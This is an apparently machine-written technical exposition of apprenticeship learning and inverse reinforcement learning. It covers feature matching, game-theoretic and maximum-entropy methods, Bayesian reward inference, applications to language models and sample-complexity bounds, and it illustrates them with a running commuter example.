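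A simpler version, the projection version, needs no quadratic programme. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, starting at $\mu^{(0)}$, and guesses that the weights are $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. After computing the best policy for that guess, it draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point on the line nearest to $\mu_E$. In the commuter's case, $\bar\mu$ moves from (0, 10) to (6, 4) and then to (8, 6), as before. The two versions can give different results once the machine has three policies, because the max-margin version searches all mixtures for the nearest point, while the projection version searches along one line.

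Both stop after at most

$$O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \varepsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations. The proof shows that each iteration shrinks the remaining distance by at least a certain factor. Let $d$ be the distance from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu_E$. The new policy is the best possible one for the reward $\mu_E - \bar\mu$, so it gets at least as far in that direction as the human does, which is a distance of $d$. It may also stray sideways, but not by more than $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, because each discounted feature total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. By Pythagoras, the line from $\bar\mu$ to the new point then passes within

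$$d \cdot \sqrt{\frac{k}{k + (1-\gamma)^2 d^2}}$$

of $\mu_E$. The square root is below 1, and while $d$ is still above $\varepsilon$ it stays below 1 by a fixed amount. The distance therefore shrinks geometrically, and counting the steps from the largest possible starting distance down to $\varepsilon$ gives the bound. The max-margin version does at least as well in each step, since its nearest point is the best of all mixtures.

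The bound is very loose. With two features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, its explicit form allows about 1,060 iterations, but the commuter example took two. The bound also assumes that $\mu_E$ is known. In practice, the machine estimates it by averaging the discounted features over its $m$ demonstrations, and the error in that average adds to $\varepsilon$.

### The experiments of 2004

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions that each served as one feature. About one region in ten carried a positive reward. Moves failed 30% of the time, and the agent then moved in a random direction. The simulated expert followed the optimal policy.

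The experimenters compared feature matching with three ways of imitating the expert directly. The first, "mimic the expert", repeated the expert's recorded actions where it had them and acted randomly elsewhere. The other two treated all cells in a region alike, either choosing actions as frequently as the expert did in that region or always taking the expert's most common action there. Feature matching approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Mimicking the expert needed far more, and the two regional rules never reached that level because a good policy has to vary within a region. Feature matching needed even fewer demonstrations when the experimenters told the algorithm which regions carried rewards.

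The comparison gives feature matching two advantages. Its score came from whichever policy on its returned list did best under the true reward, which a deployed machine would not know. It also had an exact model of how moves worked, which the imitation rules didn't use. Still, the experiment shows how assuming that the reward is linear in the features helps. The machine has to estimate only 64 totals, while a pure mimic has to see the expert in most of the 16,384 cells.

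In the second experiment, a car drove down a simulated highway at 25 metres a second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer to any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded which of these five positions it was in and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each of the five two-minute demonstrations, and the experimenters then looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style.

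| Style demonstrated | Share of time in collision: human | Share of time in collision: machine | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
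| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The machine copied the nasty driver as faithfully as the nice one, and spent slightly more time in collision than that driver did. This is consistent with the guarantee, which measures performance by the human's own reward. If the human wants to crash, a machine that crashes performs well by that measure. The method does not check whether the human's goal is worth pursuing.

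The driving experiment is suggestive but informal evidence. There was no true reward to score the results against, and the people who demonstrated each style also picked the policy and judged whether it matched that style. The learned weights mostly make sense. For example, the weight on collisions was close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. However, the theory doesn't guarantee anything about these weights.

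### Is this just mimicry?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks the method is imitation, even though it uses rewards along the way. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he describes the weights from step 2 as a classifier that distinguishes the human from every policy the machine has found so far. The reinforcement learner then looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the human. On this reading, $w$ describes how her behavior still differs from the machine's, so it need not describe what she wants.

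Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the machine cannot learn to. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A machine trained on this rule keeps trying for stars it can't get and may end up with very few points, although it could have scored as well as the human. Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem by assuming that their learner can optimise any linear reward as well as the human can. Christiano's remedy is to have the human look at the classifier and change her own play. If it identifies her by the stars, she stops collecting them and demonstrates again. This requires new demonstrations, so it doesn't work once the learning phase has ended.

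He also concludes that the method will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that shows up in the features. This is true of the mixture that matches $\mu_E$, because equal feature expectations mean equal value, but a single route on the list can be better than the expert's behavior. Suppose a commuter has never heard of the valley road and tosses a coin every morning between the other two routes. Her feature expectations are (5, 5), worth 5 to her. If the machine starts with the scenic route, it adds the quick route and stops, because an even mixture of the two matches her exactly. A person who inspected the list and knew that she preferred speed could pick the quick route alone, which is worth 6.67 to her. But the improvement would come from that person's knowledge, and the list would still lack the valley road, which is better on both features than what she does now.

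Starting with the valley road is no better, because the machine then compares her (5, 5) with the road's (8, 6) and infers that she dislikes both speed and scenery, with weights proportional to (−3, −1). It then works down from (8, 6) to match her (5, 5).

### Doing better than the human

A machine that knew she could not dislike speed or scenery would not make that inference. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume knowledge of this kind, and their algorithm can produce a policy substantially better than the expert's. As Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, set it out, the weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1. Write $V^i(\pi)$ for the discounted total of feature $i$ under policy $\pi$. The machine then looks for the policy whose smallest advantage over the human, across all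 the features, is as large as possible:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi} \min_i \left[V^i(\pi) - V^i(\pi_E)\right]$$

The demonstrator's true reward is a weighted average of the features, so a policy that beats her by at least $v^*$ on every feature also beats her by at least $v^*$ overall. The margin $v^*$ is never negative, because the machine can always do what she does.

This is a zero-sum game. The machine picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights that make the machine look worst beside the human, and the machine wants the policy that holds up best. The algorithm plays the game over many rounds:

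1. Give every feature the same weight, $1/k$.
2. Compute the best policy $\pi_t$ for the current weights.
3. Multiply each weight $w_i$ by $b^{V^i(\pi_t) - V^i(\pi_E)}$, where $b$ is a number below 1, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Features on which the policy trails the human gain weight, and features on which it leads lose weight.
4. After $T$ rounds, return an even mixture of all the policies computed.

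For the coin-tossing commuter, the first round weights speed and scenery equally, which makes the valley road the best response. That road scores 3 more than she does on speed but only 1 more on scenery, so weight shifts towards scenery. Once scenery has more than two thirds of the weight, the scenic route becomes the best response. It scores 5 less than she does on speed, so weight shifts back towards speed. Over many rounds the mixture settles at five parts valley road to one part scenic route. Its feature expectations are (6.67, 6.67), which is 1.67 above hers on both features, so the machine is sure to score 6.67 to her 5 without knowing how she trades speed against scenery.

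The algorithm needs on the order of $\log k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ rounds, where $k$ is the number of features. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$, compared with $k \log k$ for the 2004 method. With 64 features, these factors are about 4 and 266, ignoring constants.

The improvement depends entirely on knowing the sign of each weight. Syed and colleagues point out that a designer who lacks this knowledge can add the negative of every feature to the list. Any lead over the demonstrator on a feature is then an equal deficit on its negative, so the best possible $v^*$ is zero and the machine must match the demonstrator exactly. A designer who gets a sign wrong does worse. For example, a machine built on the assumption that every driver dislikes collisions will fail as an apprentice to the nasty driver, though that may be the right outcome.

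Syed and colleagues also removed the coin toss at the start of both methods. If a commuter's machine tosses a coin once to choose between the quick route and the scenic one, she gets that route forever, even if it is the wrong one and only the average over many tosses would suit her. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times $x_{sa}$ that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The feature totals and the constraints that make $x$ physically possible are all linear in $x$, so one linear programme can find the best policy directly. On every visit to state $s$, that policy chooses afresh, taking action $a$ with probability $x_{sa} / \sum_{a'} x_{sa'}$. In their experiments this ran up to a hundred times faster than the game-based method. Abbeel and Ng had suggested this approach at the end of their paper.

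### Adversarial imitation

With linear features, the opponent in this game can only penalise differences in $k$ totals. In 2016 Ho and Ermon let it penalise almost any difference, without anyone having to choose features by hand. In their method, generative adversarial imitation learning, a neural network learns to tell the human's states and actions from the machine's, and the machine earns reward when the network classifies its behaviour as the human's. But according to Junca and Leiva's *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025), the resulting optimisation problem lacks the convex structure that guarantees like those of the earlier methods depend on.

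When the number of demonstrations is fixed, a strong opponent has drawbacks as well as benefits. If the commuter happened to brake for a cyclist at the same corner on all three recorded mornings, a flexible enough network can use the braking to tell her driving from the machine's, and the machine will learn to brake there. A comparison of sixty-four regional totals is less likely to pick up such coincidences. Without that short list of features, the network needs some other limit to keep the machine from copying them.

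Adversarial training also requires the machine to try out each new policy, in the world or in a good simulator, so that the network has behaviour to compare with the human's. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) gives performance bounds for these online methods, as well as for offline methods, which have only the recorded data, and interactive methods, which can ask the expert questions.

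### Learning from records alone

Offline learning matters where practice would be dangerous or unethical, as in a hospital. The obvious offline method is behavioural cloning, which copies the human's action in each state. It can work very well. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, recount how ALVINN, a neural network with five hidden units, learned in the 1980s to steer from camera images and drove across North America. The usual problem is that small errors compound over time, as *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes. A slightly wrong turn can lead to a state the human never visited, where the machine has no action to copy.

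*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) builds on energy-based distribution matching (EDM), which Jarrett and colleagues published in 2020. EDM tries to make the machine visit the same states as the human as well as choose the same actions. It estimates those visits with a statistical model, so the machine can learn from recorded data without having to act. Islam's first extension sorts demonstrations into groups with different goals. The next, THEMES, lets goals change partway through a demonstration. The most elaborate, CCHAL, also learns from demonstrations that ended badly and gives more weight to the decisions that mattered most.

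On one set of hospital records, behavioural cloning reached an F1 score of 0.50, where 1 means perfect agreement with the recorded treatment decisions. EDM reached 0.70, THEMES 0.84 and CCHAL 0.86. On the largest set, CCHAL and THEMES tied at about 0.94. These scores measure how closely each method copied the clinicians, so they don't show that patients would do as well under the machine, let alone better. In one case that Islam presents, CCHAL recommended treatment seven hours before the clinicians began it, and the records cannot show whether that would have helped.

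A classroom trial with 104 undergraduates did measure outcomes. The students worked through twelve probability problems with tutoring software and chose for each one whether to solve it alone, study a worked example or work with the tutor. In one group, a policy that EDM had learned from the choices of 244 earlier students overrode a student's choice when it differed from the policy's. In a second group, a policy trained by conventional reinforcement learning on the records of 2,716 students did the same. A third group got one of the three formats at random, a condition that Islam labels "Expert".

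The EDM group did better than the random group on four of five measures of learning, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.038. It did better than the rival policy's group on all five, but only the difference in test scores adjusted for prior knowledge was significant (p = 0.048). All of these tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test would put that last p-value near 0.10. The EDM group also spent longer with the software than the rival's group, which may explain part of its lead. The clearest difference was that EDM overrode 28% of the students' choices, while the rival overrode 67%. The trial is decent evidence that a policy learned from a small set of demonstrations can match one trained on eleven times as many students, but weak evidence that it is better.

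### Adding a prior guess

Junca and Leiva return to the question of how to outperform a flawed human, and replace Syed and Schapire's knowledge of signs with a rough guess at the whole reward. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Their machine starts from a guess $\hat c$ and looks for the cost function $c$ that minimises

$$\alpha \|c - \hat c\|_2^2 + \left[\text{human's cost under } c - \text{lowest possible cost under } c\right]$$

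The first term penalises departures from the guess. The second is the human's regret if $c$ were her true cost function, so it penalises cost functions under which her behaviour is far from optimal. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. At $\alpha = 0$ the guess has no effect, and with a suitable limit on the possible cost functions the problem reduces to the earlier kind of apprenticeship learning.

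They tested this on a shop that holds up to 15 items and faces random demand averaging 10 a day. Each item actually costs 3 to order and 0.5 to store, and sells for 15, so the best policy restocks to 14. The simulated human acts as if ordering cost 5 and storage cost 8, and so keeps too little in stock. The machine's prior guess was 4 for ordering, 2 for storage and 14 for the price. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it learned values of 3.4 for ordering, 2.3 for storage and 14.1 for the price. Its policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two items.

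So the machine did better than the human demonstrator. But its estimate of the storage cost, where the human was most mistaken, was close to the prior guess of 2 and far from the true 0.5, so much of the correction came from that guess. The machine could also draw unlimited samples of the human's behaviour, which a fixed number of demonstrations would not allow.

In a second test, on a grid with obstacles, the prior correctly marked a random half of the obstacles and goals and left the rest blank. A moderate $\alpha$ brought the learned costs closer to the true costs, while the policy stayed much the same. When $\alpha$ was too large, the machine overlooked obstacles that neither the prior nor the demonstrations covered well. Junca and Leiva leave the choice of $\alpha$ as an open problem. The demonstrations can't determine the right $\alpha$, because a human who departs from the prior may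 be making a mistake or may want something the prior left out.

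## How does a machine weigh rival goals when people make mistakes?

A machine that assumes people never make mistakes can draw absurd conclusions from a single slip. Suppose the commuter takes the quick route on nineteen mornings and the scenic route on one, because she missed her turning. The machine must treat both choices as optimal, which is possible only if she values the two routes equally, so it has to conclude that she does. If it only has type 1 and type 2 to choose from, it must rule out both.

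Methods that maximise the margin have a similar weakness. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these methods do badly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which often happens when the demonstrator is imperfect.

The usual repair is to assume Boltzmann choice, under which the scenic morning counts against type 1 without ruling it out.

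### Boltzmann-rational choice

A Boltzmann-rational human in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

where $Q^*$ is computed from her reward function $R$ alone, without Cao and colleagues' bonus for variety, and $\beta$ is her reliability. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random. For the type 1 commuter, the scenic route's $Q^*$ is 1 lower than the quick route's, so she takes the quick route with probability $e^\beta/(1+e^\beta)$. That is 52% at $\beta = 0.1$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$.

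Economists reach the same kind of formula without assuming any mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which each action carries an extra reward that the person sees and the observer does not. The commuter might have a parcel to drop off on the scenic route. She always takes the best option, but her choices look random to the observer. If the hidden rewards follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choice probabilities take the exponential form, and $1/\beta$ measures how widely the hidden rewards vary.

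So when the driver takes the scenic route one morning, she may be making a mistake or running a sensible errand, and the formula fits both. The difference matters once the machine takes over the driving, because preventing a mistake helps her, while overriding an errand leaves her worse off. The machine cannot tell which it is doing from choice frequencies alone. Systematic errors, such as those caused by a false belief about roadworks, need a different model.

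The formula can also apply to whole courses of action. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes a general version in which a person picks one item from any set, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$. A demonstration is then a choice from the set of all possible behaviours, which is often too large to list.

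### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used this noise model to assign probabilities to reward functions. Their method has three ingredients:

- The prior $P(R)$ is the probability that the machine gives each reward function before it sees any demonstrations.
- The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability that a human with reward $R$ would have produced the demonstrations $D$. They assume that her policy stays the same throughout, so the likelihood is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of her recorded actions.
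- The posterior $P(R \mid D)$ is the updated probability. By Bayes' theorem, it is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

When there are only two types, a type 1 commuter takes the quick route with probability $e^\beta/(1+e^\beta)$ and a type 2 commuter with probability $1/(1+e^\beta)$. The ratio of these probabilities is $e^\beta$, so each quick trip multiplies the odds in favour of type 1 by $e^\beta$, and each scenic trip divides them by $e^\beta$. If the odds start even, three quick trips raise them to $e^{3\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ these odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are only 1.35 to 1, a probability of 0.57.

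| Recorded mornings | Probability of type 1 at β = 0.1 | At β = 1 | At β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quick | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| Two quick, one scenic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Nineteen quick, one scenic | 0.86 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

A single slip no longer ruins the inference, but the machine's confidence now depends heavily on the value chosen for $\beta$, the person's reliability. Ramachandran and Amir treat $\beta$ as a fixed parameter, though they note that it is strictly an unknown. If the machine starts by giving $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$ equal probability, then after three quick trips the probability of type 1 is 0.81. The probability that $\beta = 1$ also rises, from 0.5 to 0.62, because a reliable person is more likely to make consistent choices.

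The prior also matters when there are many possible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a machine with no background knowledge. For tasks where most states have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both peaked at zero. For tasks with a definite goal, they suggest a prior that favours very high or very low rewards over those in between.

They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case. When the human's policy is optimal and fully known, that algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. Its penalty on large rewards therefore amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

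Their formula for the posterior treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, but that denominator depends on the reward function. Raising every reward by the same amount would therefore make a reward function look more probable, even though behaviour would stay the same. Using the full choice probability, as in the commuter calculation, avoids this problem.

### Sampling the posterior

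A reward function with a separate number for each of a thousand states has far too many possibilities to check one by one. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions:

1. Start at a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random, with one state's reward slightly changed, for instance.
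3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal there. If it is not, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps because the two rewards are so similar.
4. Move to the neighbour if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Step 4 needs only a ratio, so the machine never has to compute the total probability of the data. The average of the visited reward functions estimates the posterior mean.

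Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk settles quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states $N$, if the prior is uniform and no reward is larger than about $1/N$. The limit on rewards restricts the result, although they call it harmless because one can scale the rewards up again afterwards. Shrinking the rewards while leaving $\beta$ alone amounts to assuming a less reliable human, and raising $\beta$ to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially with $N$. The proof therefore covers humans whose choices carry little information, which leaves the posterior fairly flat and easy to explore.

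PolicyWalk also takes a lot of computation because it plans repeatedly. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler with a much simpler calculation at each step. The sampler can use the slope of the posterior to guide its moves, scales better than PolicyWalk, and works when states are continuous.

In the original experiments, the simulated demonstrators moved through random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. Some had stopped learning before they reached the optimal policy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian inference estimated the true rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. Neither kind of demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, which is some evidence that the method can work even when its noise model is inexact. In a further test on simulated adventure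 games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar situations did better than one that treated every state separately.

### Maximum entropy

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching also gives no principled way to choose among the many mixtures of policies that produce the same feature totals as an imperfect human. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the human's average feature counts and is otherwise as spread out as possible.

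Let $f_\zeta$ be the feature counts along a path $\zeta$, and let $\tilde f$ be their average over the $m$ demonstrations. The machine maximises the entropy $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ subject to

$$\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta = \tilde f$$

Attaching a multiplier to each feature's constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives, when actions have certain outcomes,

$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(w)}$$

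where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers $w$ play the part of reward weights. This is Boltzmann choice among whole paths, with reliability folded into the size of the weights.

To find the weights, the machine maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The slope of the average log-probability is

$$\nabla_w = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid w)\, f_\zeta$$

the human's feature counts minus the counts that the model predicts. If the commuter takes the quick route on three mornings out of four, a model with zero weights predicts two out of four. The machine raises the quick route's weight relative to the scenic route's until the prediction reaches three out of four, where the gap between the weights is $\log 3$, or 1.10. There are usually too many paths to enumerate, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the trip to find the probability of each action,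 then forwards to count expected visits to each state.

Once the counts match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, but the machine also reproduces the human's mistakes on average. A machine can try to avoid those mistakes by planning with the learned weights, which here means taking the quick route every morning.

Modeling people as choosing among whole paths can lead to different conclusions about their preferences than modeling them as choosing one action at a time. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B. The first junction offers path 3 or a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. Under the action-by-action model that Ramachandran and Amir use, path 3 has a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. Under maximum entropy, which assigns probabilities to whole paths, each has a probability of one third. If a driver takes path 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter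 of the time, the first model implies that she likes all three equally, while the second implies that path 3 has a higher reward than either of the others by $\log 2$.

Ziebart and colleagues regard the first pattern as a defect because they think equally good behaviour should be equally likely. But their own rule makes her twice as likely to turn towards paths 1 and 2, which is hard to justify if those paths differ only in which side of a small square they pass.

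### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS records from 25 drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving, and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They modelled the road network as over 300,000 states, each a road segment, with 900,000 possible moves between them. They described each route with 22 features, which measured the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each type.

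The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the rest, roughly 1,850 trips, and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
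| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann, action by action (better version) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other models were statistically significant, but it beat the action-by-action model by only about one percentage point of route distance. It did better on probability, making a driver's actual route about 2.9 times as probable, on a geometric average, as the action-by-action model did. More accurate probabilities help a machine judge between explanations, as when Ziebart and colleagues used the model to infer where a driver was heading from the first part of a trip.

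The study tested predictions, not whether the learned costs matched what the drivers cared about. It also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so it cannot show how well the method learns one person's preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a later, much larger Google Maps system that learned 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

### When outcomes are random

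The 2008 method needs a correction when the same action can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a short cut over a level crossing is worth 4 to a commuter when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed, and the gate is equally likely to be open or closed. The main road is always worth 3. The short cut is worth 2 on average, so a sensible commuter usually avoids it.

The 2008 approximation for random environments weights each path by the exponential of its reward times the probability of its outcomes. The short cut's weight is $\tfrac12 e^4 + \tfrac12 e^0 = 27.8$ and the main road's is $e^3 = 20.1$, so the model predicts that she will take the short cut 58% of the time. It gives the lucky path a large weight, as if she could have known that the gate would be open. A machine using this model could then mistake her caution for a dislike of the crossing.

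Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, let each action depend only on what the person has seen so far. The method still matches feature counts and still learns from the difference between them, but it averages over future outcomes before it takes the exponential:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

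The human chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. The short cut now has a $Q$ of 2 and the main road has a $Q$ of 3, so the predicted share of short cuts falls to 27%. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum would give the ordinary equations for optimal planning.

One test of maximum causal entropy used a simulated helicopter and five demonstrations of 100 steps each, in which a good hovering controller acted with added noise. A maximum-margin method produced a poor controller because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. Planning with the costs learned by maximum causal entropy produced flights that scored at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better. This is encouraging for small $m$, though the learner had the right form of cost function and an exact model of the helicopter.

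### One estimate or a whole distribution

The maximum entropy method gives a distribution over paths but only one set of reward weights, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives a distribution over rewards. Their results may agree closely when the machine has thousands of demonstrations, but can differ greatly when it has only a handful.

Maximum entropy returns the same gap between the weights, 1.10, whether the commuter takes the quick route on three mornings out of four or on 300 out of 400. The Bayesian machine at $\beta = 1$ gives type 1 a probability of 0.88 after four mornings and practically 1 after 400. A statistician could add a margin of error to the maximum entropy estimate, roughly 1.15 after four mornings and 0.115 after 400, but the first margin is larger than the estimate.

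When all three observed mornings are quick, there is no finite estimate. However large the gap becomes, the model still predicts slightly fewer than three quick mornings in three, so following the slope keeps moving the weights apart. The usual remedy is to require only an approximate match. If the predicted share of quick mornings may fall short by 0.1, the gap settles at $\log 9$, or 2.20, and if it may fall short by 0.01, at $\log 99$, or 4.60. The chosen tolerance therefore limits the gap much as a prior would.

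The probabilities can change what the machine should do. Suppose a new road opens that is worth 1.6 to either type. After three quick trips, a machine that acts on its best guess treats the commuter as type 1 and takes the quick route, which it values at 2. A machine that averages over its posterior at $\beta = 0.1$ values the quick route at only 1.57, so it takes the new road. At $\beta = 1$ the average is 1.95, so it takes the quick route.

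Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the machine must choose a single policy, planning with the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss. The machine needs the full posterior distribution to calculate this mean, but can discard the distribution afterwards. Averaging over possible rewards in this way helps when there are few demonstrations, provided that the assumed $\beta$ and prior are reasonable.

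### Learning rewards for language models

The same methods apply to text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The standard way to learn from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the demonstrated text token by token. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, this training is equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning, and that one can recover a reward for each token from the tuned model.

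In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learn an explicit reward by training a second network, the critic, to tell good reasoning from bad. The language model then learns by reinforcement to write reasoning that the critic scores highly. If all the good examples came from the expert and all the bad ones from the model, the critic could learn to recognise the expert's style. So they also count the model's text as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and add expert text with deliberate errors to the bad examples.

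They tested three language models on three sets of questions. People wrote the demonstrations for school arithmetic, and language models wrote those for medicine and general science. For each pairing of model and question set, they tried a critic that scored only the end of the reasoning, one that scored every fifteenth token, and one that scored every token. The best of the three beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine pairings. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of questions correctly, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning, but scoring every token cut this to 38.4%. On general science, Llama3.1-8B did worse with the best learned reward (43.3%) than with fine-tuning (47.2%).

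The large gain on arithmetic is convincing, but the count of seven overstates the method's advantage, because the method had three attempts at each pairing and fine-tuning had only one. Checking for the expert's final answer is also much like using an answer key when the expert is right, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers are correct rather than from inferring what makes the expert's reasoning good.

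In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over rewards rather than the single estimate the critic supplies. Their demonstrator is a language model trained to avoid toxic text, and they infer its goal by comparing its completions with those of the original model. They start from a Gaussian prior over reward weights, model the choice between two completions with the Boltzmann formula, and update a Gaussian approximation to the posterior in rounds.

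They treat a shrinking posterior as evidence that the ambiguity is going away. But with this likelihood and this approximation, a correctly computed update can never widen the distribution, whatever the data contain, and the assumed reliability affects how fast it narrows. As a more informative check, they retrained the original model on the inferred reward and found that toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward.

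## How many demonstrations are enough?

A posterior can narrow regardless of what the data contain, so we can't judge from its width whether the machine has seen enough demonstrations. Sample-complexity bounds instead give the amount of data that is sufficient, or that any method would need, to keep the loss and the chance of failure within chosen limits.

The number of demonstrations a machine needs depends on its aim. The number grows with the number of features if the machine is to match the human's performance on features it can measure, and with the number of states if it is to copy her action by action. Recovering the rewards that fit her behaviour also requires knowing what would have happened if she had acted differently, which demonstrations alone may never show.

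### A bound for matching performance

Feature matching uses $\hat\mu_E$, the average of the discounted feature totals over the $m$ demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved how large $m$ must be for this average to be good enough. They assume the machine already has a model of the environment, so $m$ counts only demonstrations by the human.

Each demonstration supplies one total per feature, between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ brings it between 0 and 1, the range in which Hoeffding's inequality takes its simplest form. According to that inequality, the average of $m$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. For feature $i$ this gives

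$$P\big((1-\gamma)\,|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i| > \tau\big) \leq 2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$$

All $k$ averages have to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is inaccurate is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most $2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 m}$.

It remains to choose $\tau$. Suppose the machine may lose at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the human. Abbeel and Ng allow half of this for the distance between the machine's feature expectations and $\hat\mu_E$, and half for the distance between $\hat\mu_E$ and the true $\mu_E$. A list of $k$ errors has a length of at most $\sqrt{k}$ times its largest entry, so it is enough for every feature to be within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ of its true value. After the rescaling, that means $\tau = (1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. Requiring the chance of failure to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

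$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

The number of states does not appear. Nor does the human's skill, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any policy that stays the same throughout.

The driving simulator has 15 features. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a 5% chance of failure and $\varepsilon = 1$, the fraction is $30/0.01 = 3{,}000$ and the logarithm is $\log 600 \approx 6.4$, so the bound is about 19,200 demonstrations.

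### When the number is already fixed

A machine at the end of its learning phase can't ask for more demonstrations, so the useful calculation runs the other way. Solving for $\varepsilon$ with the same numbers gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2k\log(2k/\delta)}{m}} \approx \frac{139}{\sqrt{m}}$$

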